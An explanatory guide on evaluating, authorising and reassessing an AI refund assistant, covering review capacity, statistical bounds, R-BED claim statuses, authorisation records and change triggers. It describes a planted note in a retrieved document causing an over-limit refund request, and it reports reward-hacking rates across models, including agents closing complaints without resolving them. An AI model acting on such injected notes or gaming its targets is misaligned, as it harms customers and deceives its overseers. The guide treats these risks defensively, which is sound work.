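If there is too little time for a competent check, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends letting the action run within fixed limits instead of putting it in an approval queue. The European retailer could let small refunds through under a tested cap and send its reviewers the 240 that could do the most harm. It would have to count the other 360 as unreviewed when it estimates its losses.

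The number of items that need review also depends on the system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At 600 items a day, that is 235 reviews compared with 178.

### Improving review that fails the test

If reviewers miss too many planted errors, the retailer could have them record their own decision before they see the assistant's proposal, which would also show how often they disagree with the assistant. Asking reviewers about larger decisions instead of individual steps may also help. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents, but only 3% of its individual permission requests.

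Warnings can direct attention to doubtful cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 doctors, half saw the AI's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Three other language models produced the ratings, so the warnings may miss errors that all the models share.

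*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate. The retailer should therefore repeat the seeded-error test after any change to the review screen.

The retailer could also replace the reviewer with an automatic check, as Anthropic has done by default for most users of its coding agent. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Where the law requires human oversight, the retailer would have to keep a reviewer, but it could use the automatic check to cut the queue to what the reviewer has time to read.

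## Making and recording the deployment decision

The retailer's risk owner must now decide whether version 14 may pay refunds. Srivastava recommends keeping three separate records. The first is the test result, which contains the counts and logs. The second is a judgement on each claim, which explains whether those counts support it. The third is the decision, which sets out what the system may do.

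A good result in one record doesn't guarantee a good result in the next. The assistant might pass a test whose graders used last year's refund policy, so the claim would still lack support. Even if every claim has support, the risk owner might refuse to approve deployment because nobody is free to handle complaints. If a customer later loses money, separate records let the retailer find out whether the testers miscounted, someone drew too strong a conclusion from the count, or the risk owner knowingly accepted the risk.

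### Judging each claim

Srivastava gives every important claim one of four statuses (the examples are invented):

| Status | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported within bounds | The evidence is adequate for the stated version, users, conditions and period | 4 forbidden refunds in 1,000 requests: upper bound 0.9%, threshold 1% |
| Refuted | The evidence shows a breach of a required condition | The payment service pays a refund of $51 |
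| Unresolved | The evidence is too thin, too uncertain or not independent enough | 8 forbidden refunds in 1,000 requests: upper bound 1.4%, threshold 1% |
| Not applicable | Someone has explained in writing why the claim doesn't matter here | A claim about card numbers, which the assistant cannot read |

The third example does not pass, even though 0.8% is below the threshold, because the upper bound is above it. The team needs more trials or a better assistant. A reviewer should check the reason for each "not applicable" status, which is the easiest to misuse because it removes a claim without testing.

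### Five possible decisions

R-BED allows five decisions, which might look like this for the refund assistant:

- **Deploy:** version 14 pays refunds of up to $50 to all English-speaking customers for 90 days.
- **Restrict:** it does so for some of them, for 30 days, while the retailer collects more evidence.
- **Escalate:** the risk owner lacks the authority to accept a risk to customers' data and passes the decision up. Meanwhile the assistant does nothing beyond what it already had permission to do.
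- **Remediate:** engineers repair the payment limit, and an independent tester repeats the test.
- **Stop:** the retailer withdraws the assistant, temporarily or for good.

To deploy or restrict the system, a named person must sign a dated authorisation with an expiry date. After that date the system is no longer authorised, even if nothing has gone wrong. A refuted claim rules out full deployment, and so does an unresolved claim about a severe or irreversible harm. The retailer could still choose a restricted launch despite the risk of such a harm, but only if a tested safeguard outside the model prevents the harm. Anyone who makes an exception must record a reason, an approver and an expiry date, and the exception doesn't change the status of any claim.

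Srivastava acknowledges that these rules check the record rather than the system, so an unsafe system could satisfy all of them if the tests were poor. It is also unknown whether the rules would block bad launches without blocking many good ones.

Cuneo and colleagues' method has three conditions for deployment. The organisation needs technical evidence and permission under law, contract and its own policy, and someone accountable must accept the residual risk. In their example of a fictional bank, the existing payment services work well, but nobody has tested them with the new assistant. The bank therefore authorises engineers to build and evaluate the assistant, but not to deploy it.

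### The refund agent in R-BED

R-BED (Risk-Based Evaluability Design) is one independent researcher's specification, and nobody has tested whether it improves decisions. It sorts evidence under thirteen headings: six on technical failure, four on controls and three on consequences. It has no total score, so good accuracy results cannot make up for an untested control.

Srivastava illustrates it with invented data for a customer-support agent that can read customer records and policy documents and start refunds. In one scenario, a note planted in a retrieved document leads the agent to request a refund above its limit while sending the customer a plausible reply. A grader who reads only the reply would miss the refund request.

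| Claim | Test | Result | 95% interval | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A planted note cannot override the refund policy | 20 scenarios with planted notes | 3 over-limit calls | 3.2% to 37.9% | Refuted |
| The server rejects over-limit refunds, whatever the model writes | 25 forced attempts | 0 completed | 0 to 13.7% | Unresolved |
| The same claim, after engineers add a separate server-side check | 60 forced attempts | 0 completed | 0 to 6.0% | Supported within bounds |
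| Only the logged-in customer can see their account data | 60 forced attempts | 0 disclosures | 0 to 6.0% | Supported within bounds |
| No unauthorised refund is ever completed | No realistic outcome data | None | None | Unresolved |

Srivastava sets the threshold for over-limit refunds and for disclosures at 10% for a restricted pilot in which people still approve refunds. A general release would need a far lower threshold.

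These are two-sided 95% intervals, which leave a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The earlier formula for clean trials put the whole 5% at the upper end, so it gives lower upper bounds:

two-sided: 1 − 0.025^(1/25) = 13.7%

one-sided: 1 − 0.05^(1/25) = 11.3%

Both are above 10%, so the claim is unresolved. But 30 clean attempts would give 11.6% by the two-sided method and 9.5% by the one-sided method, so the claim would pass only by the one-sided method. Srivastava uses one-sided bounds to plan the number of trials and two-sided bounds in this example. The retailer should choose both the method and the threshold before the test.

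After the first tests, the agent may run only in a sandbox, a copy of the system that moves no real money. Engineers then add the server-side check, and an independent team in the company repeats the tests. Planted notes still cause over-limit calls, but none of the 60 forced attempts ends in a payment. The agent may now handle 5% of tickets for 30 days. Staff compare attempted with completed refunds every day and rehearse an intervention every week. The authorisation ends early if an over-limit refund goes through, a rehearsal fails, or the model, a tool or the server-side check changes version.

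The example has a gap. The claim about planted notes remains refuted because the notes still work on the model. Under R-BED's rules, this blocks full deployment even if the claim about unauthorised refunds later gains support. The team could replace the refuted claim with "no planted note can cause an over-limit refund to be paid", which is closer to the harm that matters. This seems legitimate as long as the team keeps the old claim and its result in the record.

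### Why the 5% cap does not block the harm

The 5% cap limits how many tickets the agent handles, but a planted note works just as well on those tickets as it would in full service. If the company assigns tickets to the pilot at random, an attacker who sends 20 tickets has a 64% chance that at least one reaches the agent (1 − 0.95^20).

The server-side check, which runs outside the model, stops the payment. A second server-side control limits every data query to the logged-in customer's account, which blocks disclosures to anyone else. R-BED would not allow the pilot based on the 5% cap alone, because disclosing a customer's data is irreversible.

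The two upper bounds also give a rough worst case. Suppose 100 tickets with planted notes reach the agent. At most 37.9% of them would lead to an over-limit call, and at most 6.0% of those calls would lead to a payment:

100 × 0.379 × 0.060 = 2.3 over-limit refunds

This assumes that the forced attempts resemble the calls real attackers would cause. The risk owner must decide whether two or three such refunds would be tolerable, given that each could be for any amount above the limit.

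### What could support "never"

The example's last claim, that no unauthorised refund is ever completed, is a problem for the method. Srivastava leaves it unresolved until there are outcomes from realistic use, but no finite number of clean cases can show that something never happens. After 1,000 clean refunds, the one-sided upper bound on the rate of unauthorised refunds is 0.3%, and after a million it is still 0.0003%. If counts were the only admissible evidence, the claim would stay unresolved and the agent could never go into full use.

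A series of tests with no failures can also mislead. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that the tests may all have been easy, or that a flaw in how testers generated them may have excluded the inputs that cause failure.

The design of the payment service is a better basis for claiming "never". *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a gate that checks every proposed tool call against a written policy, with a mathematical proof that it allows only calls that satisfy the policy. The guarantee depends on three conditions: every call that matters goes through the gate, the gate has accurate account data, and the policy is right. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) reaches a similar result for gates that contain no language model, and notes that the guarantee covers which actions can run, not how the model behaves.

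The policy is often the weak point. In *NOMOS* (2026), a language model turned written policies into rules for a gate of this kind. With one check on those rules left out, 2.1% to 14.3% of attacks succeeded, depending on the test suite.

The retailer should therefore divide the claim in two. The first claim, "The payment service cannot refund more than $50 on an order, or refund anyone but the logged-in customer", is about ordinary software. Engineers can support it by inspecting the code or proving it correct, and by confirming that no other route leads to the money. They can then check their work by trying to force refunds that break these limits. The second claim, "The assistant never approves a refund that the policy forbids", depends on the model's judgement, so the retailer has to replace it with a claim that the failure rate is below a stated threshold.

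Even a proof leaves some doubt, because it may contain a mistake. Strigini (2025), in workshop slides, imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most a 1 in 10 million chance of an accident per flight, and the other 10% have a 1 in 100 chance. A passenger who cannot tell which kind of model they are on faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000 per flight, almost all of it from the chance that the certification was wrong.

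Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, show how this doubt combines with experience. Let p be the probability that the software has no relevant fault, and f its failure rate if it does have one. The chance that it handles n cases without failing is

p + (1 − p)(1 − f)^n

As n grows, the second part shrinks towards zero but p remains. Confidence in a very long run without failures can therefore come only from p, which depends on analysing the software rather than on counting.

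Past operation can still justify a limited amount of further operation. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculate how much, using the most pessimistic assumptions that fit a given p:

| Initial confidence that there is no fault | Further operation that will be free of failures, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 times the past amount |
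| 82% | The same as the past amount |
| 92% | 5 times the past amount |
| Just under 95% | 100 times the past amount |

If engineers are 92% sure that the payment limit has no fault, 1,000 clean refunds give 95% confidence that the next 5,000 will also be clean. The calculation assumes that refunds are independent and that conditions stay the same. The 92% is a judgement that nobody can measure directly. That much confidence may be reasonable for a short piece of payment code, but hardly for a language model.

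### Weighing benefit, delay and the existing process

The risk owner also has to consider what happens if the assistant doesn't launch. Staff make mistakes too, and customers wait longer for a reply from staff. Srivastava calls the relevant quantity incremental loss, which is the loss with the AI system minus the loss without it and can be negative.

Suppose the same graders examine 1,000 decisions by staff and find 8 forbidden refunds, compared with the assistant's 4 (the figures are invented). At those rates, staff would make 32 wrong payments over 4,000 requests and the assistant would make 16, so using the assistant would save up to $800. However, if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would appear nearly 40% of the time. The comparison makes it unlikely that the assistant is much worse than the staff, but doesn't establish that it is better.

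Savings should not cancel out harm to other people, as when the assistant saves the retailer $800 but wrongly refuses more customers. Srivastava also doesn't allow a business benefit to justify breaking an outright prohibition. Cuneo and colleagues require service at their fictional bank to be at least as good as it is now, with fewer interactions and no higher cost per resolved request. That cost includes failed attempts and corrections, which a simple comparison of wages with model fees would miss.

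Waiting for more evidence also has a drawback, since another month of testing would leave about 1,300 customers in the slower queue. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) argues that a system may be fit to deploy while its safety is still uncertain, if the expected level of safety is acceptable and feedback from use will quickly reduce the uncertainty. A $50 refund meets these conditions fairly well, because staff can find an error within days and repay the customer. The argument does not extend to closing accounts for suspected fraud, because a wrongly accused customer may leave and the retailer may never learn of the error.

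Before it commits to a launch, the retailer should write down the benefit it expects, as the World Economic Forum recommends. Otherwise the team can later choose whichever benefit looks best.

### The Agent Capability and Authorization Profile

The World Economic Forum's playbook of May 2026 proposes a standard document for these decisions, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP). Each profile covers one deployment in one workflow, so a company that uses the same agent for refunds and for invoices needs two. It has seven sections:

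| Section | Contents |
|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | The agent's purpose, its boundaries and a named deployment owner |
| B. Operating context | Workflow, users, systems, data, languages and jurisdictions |
| C. Authority and consequential events | Permitted, conditional and prohibited actions, with a checkpoint and approver for each event that matters |
| D. Controls and enforcement | The technical means that enforce each limit |
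| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Test results, and what the organisation must show before it widens the agent's authority |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | What the agent does in use, what goes wrong and what changes |
| G. Sign-offs and re-authorisation | Who approved the deployment, and when they must look at it again |

The organisation must pass three gates. Before it builds the system, sections A to C must be complete, D and E must exist as designs, and the deployment owner and the risk owner must approve them. Before launch, engineers must show that nobody can bypass the controls in normal operation and that the tests meet their thresholds. Staff must also have practised pausing the agent and withdrawing its access. The deployment owner and the risk owner then sign, along with security or compliance staff where the level of risk requires it. The final gate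 applies throughout live operation, when giving the agent wider authority requires new evidence in section E and new signatures in section G.

The profile specifies who signs and where the evidence goes, but leaves the organisation to set thresholds and the number of trials. R-BED is more specific about what counts as support, so the two could work well together. The World Economic Forum based the profile on workshops and interviews and describes it as an early contribution. The profile includes no data on whether organisations that use it have fewer failures.

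### Accepting the residual risk

The signature in section G means little unless the signer knows what risk remains. For each residual risk, R-BED requires either an upper bound or a plain statement that nobody could estimate it. In the example, the risk of an over-limit refund has an upper bound of 6.0% per forced attempt, while the possible harm from the refund policy itself has no estimate because there are no data. A blank entry there would look like zero risk. The company's insurance against payment fraud is recorded as a transfer of risk, because it changes who pays for a wrong refund without making one less likely.

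The retailer's authorisation record might look like this (the details are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Restrict |
| System | Version 14 |
| May do | Pay refunds of up to $50 on a random 25% of English requests |
| Period | 1 to 30 March 2027 |
| Supported claim | Forbidden refunds: upper bound 0.9%, threshold 1% |
| Unresolved claim | Wrongful refusals: none in 400 requests, upper bound 0.7%, threshold 0.5% |
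| Condition | An employee checks every refusal before the customer sees it |
| Residual risk | About 3 forbidden refunds ($150) at the upper bound; up to $2,500 a day if a fault goes unnoticed |
| No estimate | Harm from the refund policy itself |
| Accepted by | Finance director, 26 February 2027 |

The retailer chose 25% of requests because 5% would give it only about 67 in a month. Even if none of those went wrong, the upper bound on the error rate would be 4.4%. At 25%, it can expect about 330 requests, enough to bring the bound below 1% if none goes wrong. The check on refusals also needs its own test with planted errors before the risk owner can rely on it.

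### Widening in stages

If the pilot goes well, the retailer may want to add Spanish and raise the limit to $100. It should make one change at a time, because if it made both at once and errors rose, it would not know which change had caused them. Spanish refunds of $100 also need their own evidence, because testing Spanish refunds of $50 and English refunds of $100 does not cover them.

Several recent proposals share this approach. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) grants autonomy separately for each skill. An agent is promoted only with evidence of competence and a person's recorded approval, but is demoted automatically when quality falls. This asymmetry makes sense because a mistaken demotion usually only causes delay. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI in IT operations, recommends starting with actions that are frequent, reversible and easy to test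 automatically. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) similarly introduces the gate that checks an agent's actions in stages. The company first uses the gate only to log actions, then compares its decisions with existing practice, and only then lets it block actions, starting with well-understood types.

Evidence from one stage only partly supports a decision about the next. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculated how far a self-driving car's clean record in winter supports a claim about summer. In their example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones, even though the assessor was 90% confident that summer was no more dangerous. The retailer can't be that confident about Spanish, because agents tend to complete fewer tasks outside English. It should plan a full Spanish test and treat the English results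 as minor extra evidence at most.

The same caution applies to volume. Suppose R-BED's agent handles 5% of tickets for 30 days without an unauthorised refund, and engineers were 92% sure beforehand that the server-side check had no fault. By the calculation of Bishop and colleagues, this record supports further operation on five times as many tickets as the agent has already handled. The agent would reach that limit in 30 days at 25% of tickets, but in seven and a half days at 100%. If it completed the 30 days at 25% without an unauthorised refund, the combined record would support 45 days at full volume.

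A company must also be able to withdraw permission quickly, including for actions already in progress. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent whose order is waiting in a queue when the company lowers its trading limit. If the system checked the limit only when the order joined the queue, the trade would still go through. The retailer's payment service should therefore check the current limit at the moment it pays.

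Utah is trying a staged expansion of AI's role in prescription renewals. Doctronic, a health technology company, uses AI to process renewals of drugs that a clinician has already prescribed. The AI may not renew controlled substances or change a treatment. According to Healthesystems, doctors review renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions go to a pharmacy, and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards.

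About three months in, the pilot was still in its first phase, as described in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, though outside testers had found possible vulnerabilities to attack. It did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases. Checking safety first is sensible, but officials may have to decide on the second phase without knowing how much patients gain.

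Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and Doctronic's doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. If 250 patients each made one request, the AI would recommend 180 renewals and the doctors would disagree with about 16. In the first phase a doctor sees those 16 before the patient gets the drug, but in the second phase the patient may already be taking it. The sample was small and the doctors worked for the company, so the state has begun an independent review.

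The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. It objected that the state had made the agreement without consulting it, and argued that each renewal needs a clinical decision. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reports the office's reply that a doctor reviews every recommendation in the first phase. That is a good answer for that phase, but not for the second, when a doctor may see a mistaken renewal only after the patient has the drug. Before the second phase begins, people with medical expertise and the power to stop it should judge how much harm the disputed renewals could have done.

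## Deciding what triggers a reassessment

The finance director authorised version 14 for 30 days, relying on tests from February. In that time, the vendor could update the model, the legal department could rewrite the refund policy, or a holiday sale could bring in requests unlike any in the test set. After any of these events, someone would have to check whether the decision was still right.

A reassessment trigger is a change, an observation or a date that requires someone to review the decision. The retailer should define its triggers before launch, because afterwards the team has a reason to dismiss whatever happened as too minor to count. A trigger such as "a significant drop in performance" would leave room for that argument. A usable trigger is measurable and has an owner, a deadline, and a rule for what happens to the service in the meantime.

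### Changes to the system and its surroundings

The retailer's list of changes might look like this (the details are invented):

| Change | Measurable form | Owner | Deadline | Service meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The vendor's version number differs from the authorised one | Engineering lead | Same day | Staff approve every refund |
| Prompt | Someone proposes an edit to the stored text | Engineering lead | Before release | The old prompt stays live |
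| Tool or permission | The assistant's access differs from the permission table | Security manager | One hour | Payment tool off |
| Data | A field in the order database changes its meaning or source | Database manager | Before release | The old data feed stays live |
| Language | The share of messages outside English doubles in a month | Support manager | Two weeks | Staff take those conversations |
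| User group | Someone proposes to admit business customers | Head of customer support | Before access opens | Staff serve them |
| Law or refund policy | A new rule has a start date | Legal counsel | Before that date | From that date, staff decide the requests it affects |

A planned change does not have to interrupt the service, because the old version can keep running until the new one has passed its tests. The strict rules apply to changes the retailer discovers after they have happened. The World Economic Forum advises having a person review every update instead of applying it automatically, and recording each material change as a new version, along with the reason for it.

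A change in the rules can also invalidate the test. Suppose a new consumer law extends the return period from 30 days to 45. The assistant will then refuse refunds to customers who are entitled to them, and graders using the old answer key will mark those refusals as correct.

Some changes happen without anyone proposing them. Support staff might start asking the assistant to settle exchanges as well as refunds because it seems to work well. The World Economic Forum therefore wants the organisation to write down in advance which changes would take the system outside its intended use.

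### Warning signs in use

Observations come from the running service. A near miss is a failure that a safeguard stopped before it did harm, and drift is a gradual change in the system's performance or in the requests it receives.

| Observation | Measurable form | Owner | Deadline | Service meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | One refund above $50, or one customer's data shown to another | On-call manager | One hour | Payment tool off, or the whole assistant if it leaked data |
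| Near misses | Three blocked over-limit attempts with the same cause in a week | Security manager | Two working days | Staff approve requests of that type |
| Drift | Six errors in a weekly audit of 200 cases | Quality manager | Two working days | Staff approve every refund |
| Complaints | Twice the usual number per 1,000 conversations | Head of customer support | Five working days | Staff recheck the disputed decisions |
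| Overloaded reviewers | Less than 60 seconds per approval, two days in a row | Support supervisor | Same day | The assistant takes fewer requests |

Srivastava proposes similar defaults. The system stops pending review if a severe or irreversible failure causes harm. Repeated near misses of one kind lead to repairs and a new test. If reviewers have more signals than they can read, the matter goes to a higher authority, because unread signals are not being monitored. Srivastava also requires every investigation to end in at least one change to the tests, which is sensible because the existing tests did not prevent the failure.

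Near misses are awkward to use as a trigger because the support team may stop reporting them if three reports lead to extra work for the team. The retailer should instead count near misses from the payment service's log, which doesn't depend on staff reporting them.

### An alarm rule for a weekly audit

One refund of $51 disproves the claim about the payment limit, so it triggers a reassessment without a statistical test. A rise in the error rate is harder to recognise because the number of errors varies by chance from week to week.

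Suppose the assistant is in full service and staff audit 200 of its roughly 310 decisions each week. Counting errors of every kind, including wrong wording, they expect an error rate of 1%, or 2 errors a week, and they raise an alarm at 6. When errors are rare and independent, the Poisson distribution gives a good approximation of how the count varies. If the expected number is m, the chance of an alarm is

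1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6 + m⁴/24 + m⁵/120)

| True error rate | Errors expected in 200 cases | Chance of an alarm that week |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (normal) | 2 | 1.7% |
| 2% | 4 | 21% |
| 4% | 8 | 81% |

The rule gives a false alarm about once every 60 weeks and usually catches a fourfold rise within a week. It would take nearly five weeks on average to catch a doubling. By then the assistant would have made about 14 more errors than normal, which at $50 each would cost $700. The retailer could accept that for refunds, but 14 extra errors would be far too many if the assistant were closing accounts.

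Lowering the alarm to 5 errors would catch a doubling in 37% of weeks, but it would also cause false alarms in 5% of weeks. Adding up four weeks of audits works better. With 800 cases and an alarm at 13 errors, the retailer would catch a doubling 81% of the time, compared with 62% for four weeks of the original rule. Either rule would give a false alarm in roughly 6% of four-week periods. The four-week total reacts more slowly to a sudden fault, so the retailer may want to use both rules and accept a few more false alarms.

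These figures assume that the auditors notice every error. If they miss a fifth of the errors, the chance of catching a rise to 4% in a given week falls from 81% to 62%. The figures also assume that errors are independent, which is false when errors share a cause. A faulty update could produce 30 errors on Saturday, and an audit the following Thursday would find them too late. Faults like that require spending caps and automatic checks.

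### Fixed dates

An expiry date triggers a reassessment even when nobody has noticed a change. Version 14's authorisation ends on 30 March, and the deployment owner might have to start the renewal by 16 March to leave time for new tests. The service continues until 30 March, when the payment tool switches off unless the finance director has signed again.

Srivastava suggests intervals that depend mainly on how bad a failure could be, how many people it could reach and how well the safeguards work:

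| Priority | Check the signals | Review by a person | Retest safeguards | Longest authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Daily | Weekly | Monthly | 90 days |
| Second | Daily | Monthly | Quarterly | 180 days |
| Third | Weekly | Quarterly | Twice a year | 365 days |
| Lowest | Monthly | Yearly | Yearly | 365 days |

These are illustrative defaults, and no data show that 90 days is better than 60 or 120. Whatever the interval, an authorisation should not outlast the evidence behind it. If the test of the payment limit expires on 20 March, any permission that relies on it expires then too.

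### Tracing a change to the evidence

After a change, the retailer has to find out which of its evidence still holds. Srivastava's method starts from the dependencies listed with each piece of evidence. It rates each dependency as critical, relevant or peripheral, and each change as a patch, minor or major:

| Dependency | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
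| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"No effect" means the retailer only records the change. "Review" means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. "Retest" means nobody may use the evidence for a new decision until someone repeats the test, though the existing authorisation can rely on it until a stated deadline. If the evidence is invalid, the claim it supported becomes unresolved, and the risk owner has to decide whether the authorisation can stand.

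The sizes need definitions, which the table lacks. The retailer might count a corrected typo in the prompt as a patch, the vendor's update to the same model as minor, and a switch to a different model as major. Its own evidence would then fare as follows (the ratings are invented):

| Evidence | Prompt patch | Minor model update | Major model change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 graded requests (prompt and model critical) | Review | Retest | Invalid |
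| Planted-error test of staff who check refusals (prompt peripheral, model relevant) | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Attempts to get past the payment limit (both peripheral) | No effect | No effect | Review |
| Test of the language detector (depends on neither) | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The test of whether staff catch errors depends on the model. Staff who caught the old model's errors might miss a new model's, which may be subtler or come with more persuasive explanations.

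Srivastava works through the same three changes for the invented refund agent. The prompt patch affects no evidence. The minor model update requires rerunning the test on over-limit refunds and reviewing the test on customers' data. The major change invalidates the over-limit test and requires rerunning the data test and reviewing a monitoring drill, but it does not affect a drill on detection speed.

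One of those ratings looks odd. It treats the evidence for the over-limit claim as critically dependent on the model, but the claim is that a separate server rejects over-limit refunds whatever the model writes. If that is true, a new model should make little difference, and "peripheral" would be at least as defensible. A major model change would then call for a review instead of invalidating the test. Srivastava describes these ratings as assumptions chosen to reproduce an earlier results table, so the example doesn't settle how a team should rate its own evidence.

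The team that rates the dependencies also does the retesting, and can save itself work by rating one too low. R-BED partly addresses this by requiring a retest after any change larger than a patch if the evidence lists no dependencies, so the team gains nothing by leaving the list blank. An incomplete list could still go unnoticed, so an independent reviewer should check it.

A small edit can also have a large effect. Changing "refund items that arrived damaged" to "refund only items that arrived damaged" adds one word and could deny many customers a refund. The retailer should judge the size of an edit by how much it could change the assistant's decisions.

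*Accountable partial understanding* proposes a test of whether this tracing works. An auditor deliberately changes something, such as a tool permission or a line of the prompt, and measures the "invalidation latency", which is how long it takes anyone to recognise that the old evidence no longer applies. The retailer could try this in a copy of the system. If nobody notices the extra permission for three weeks, a one-hour deadline in the list of triggers offers little protection.

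### Small changes that add up

Ten patches in a row can change a system as much as one major update. R-BED does not model this, and Srivastava tells organisations to set their own limit on accumulated change.

Suppose the assistant pays forbidden refunds on 0.4% of requests, and each of six prompt patches adds 0.1 percentage points. The rate is then 1.0%, which no longer satisfies the claim of fewer than 1 in 100. A test of 1,000 requests would not reveal the effect of any single patch, because each adds only about one error. The retailer should therefore compare each new version with the last one that passed a full test, rather than with the version just before it.

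Even that comparison is weak. After six patches the retailer would expect about 10 errors where it used to find 4, but if nothing had changed, a split at least that uneven in the same direction would occur by chance about 9% of the time. So the retailer also needs a fixed limit, such as requiring a full test of the next release after five patches or 90 days, however harmless each edit seemed.

### Why a new model counts as a major change

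Recent measurements of cheating suggest that a model swap should trigger a reassessment rather than be treated as routine maintenance, even if the new model scores higher on general benchmarks. Cheating, or reward hacking, means exploiting a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. For example, a support agent whose target is closed tickets might mark complaints as resolved without resolving them.

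In early December 2026, the AI safety startup Gray Swan published its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models as agents. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, cheating rates over 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time. Switching vendors could therefore greatly change how often an assistant cheats.

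A model can do well on one kind of risk while a closely related model does badly on another. Two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, resisted prompt injection best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives an equivalent figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. This difference probably matters more than the difference in cheating for a refund assistant, which reads whatever customers type.

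Some swaps change less. Britain's AI Security Institute measured how often models cheated in its tests of hacking skill, with 475 runs for each model. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Differences that small could easily be chance. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the institute attributes cheating largely to how developers train a model, not only to how capable it is. A retailer therefore can't infer from a higher capability score that the new model will cheat less.

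The rates also depend on the test. On CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time, against 4.1% on Gray Swan's scenarios. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* adds that the next-lowest rate on CheatBench was 39%, for Muse Spark 1.3, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places on Gray Swan's list. The two lists may not cover the same models. Neither list measures how often an assistant would mishandle the retailer's refunds, but both are good reasons to discard the old test results when the model changes.

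### Updates the retailer does not control

The retailer may not know that the model has changed. A contract for a fixed version should state how much notice the vendor gives before retiring that version and whether the retailer can go back to it after a failed switch. Retirement forces a major change on the vendor's schedule, so the retailer should start testing a replacement when the vendor announces the date.

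A version number may stay the same while the vendor changes something around the model, such as a safety filter. The retailer can look for this by sending the same 50 test requests every day, chosen because version 14 has always decided them the same way. If an update changes the decision on 5% of such requests, the chance that at least one of the 50 changes is

1 − 0.95^50 = 92%

If the update affects only 1% of them, the chance falls to 39%. The daily test takes little effort and can detect a large change, and the weekly audit may catch smaller ones.

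Keeping an old version is also risky, because an update may fix a weakness that attackers already know about. Delaying the update for two weeks of tests leaves the system exposed during that time. In that case, the retailer could install the update immediately and have staff approve every refund until the tests are finished.

Other companies' incidents could warn the retailer about a model it uses, but reports of them tend to be late and vague. Manifold Security examined 59 publicly reported cases in which AI agents did harm that their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, and that only 12% of the reports named the exact model and version. Most of a 90-day authorisation could pass before the retailer heard of a problem, and it might still not know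 whether its version was affected.

### Two legal approaches to change

The EU AI Act and American medical device law both face the question of when a changed system needs a new assessment.

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the formal check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A company takes over the provider's duties if it substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system or puts an ordinary AI system to a high-risk use, such as having a general office assistant rank job applicants.

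The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime, following a written plan. Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days of learning about them and sooner in the most serious cases. Deployers must also monitor the system and tell the provider about serious incidents. An ordinary refund assistant would fall outside these duties, but the definition of a substantial modification is still a useful model for the retailer, because it is based on what a change does and whether anyone planned for it.

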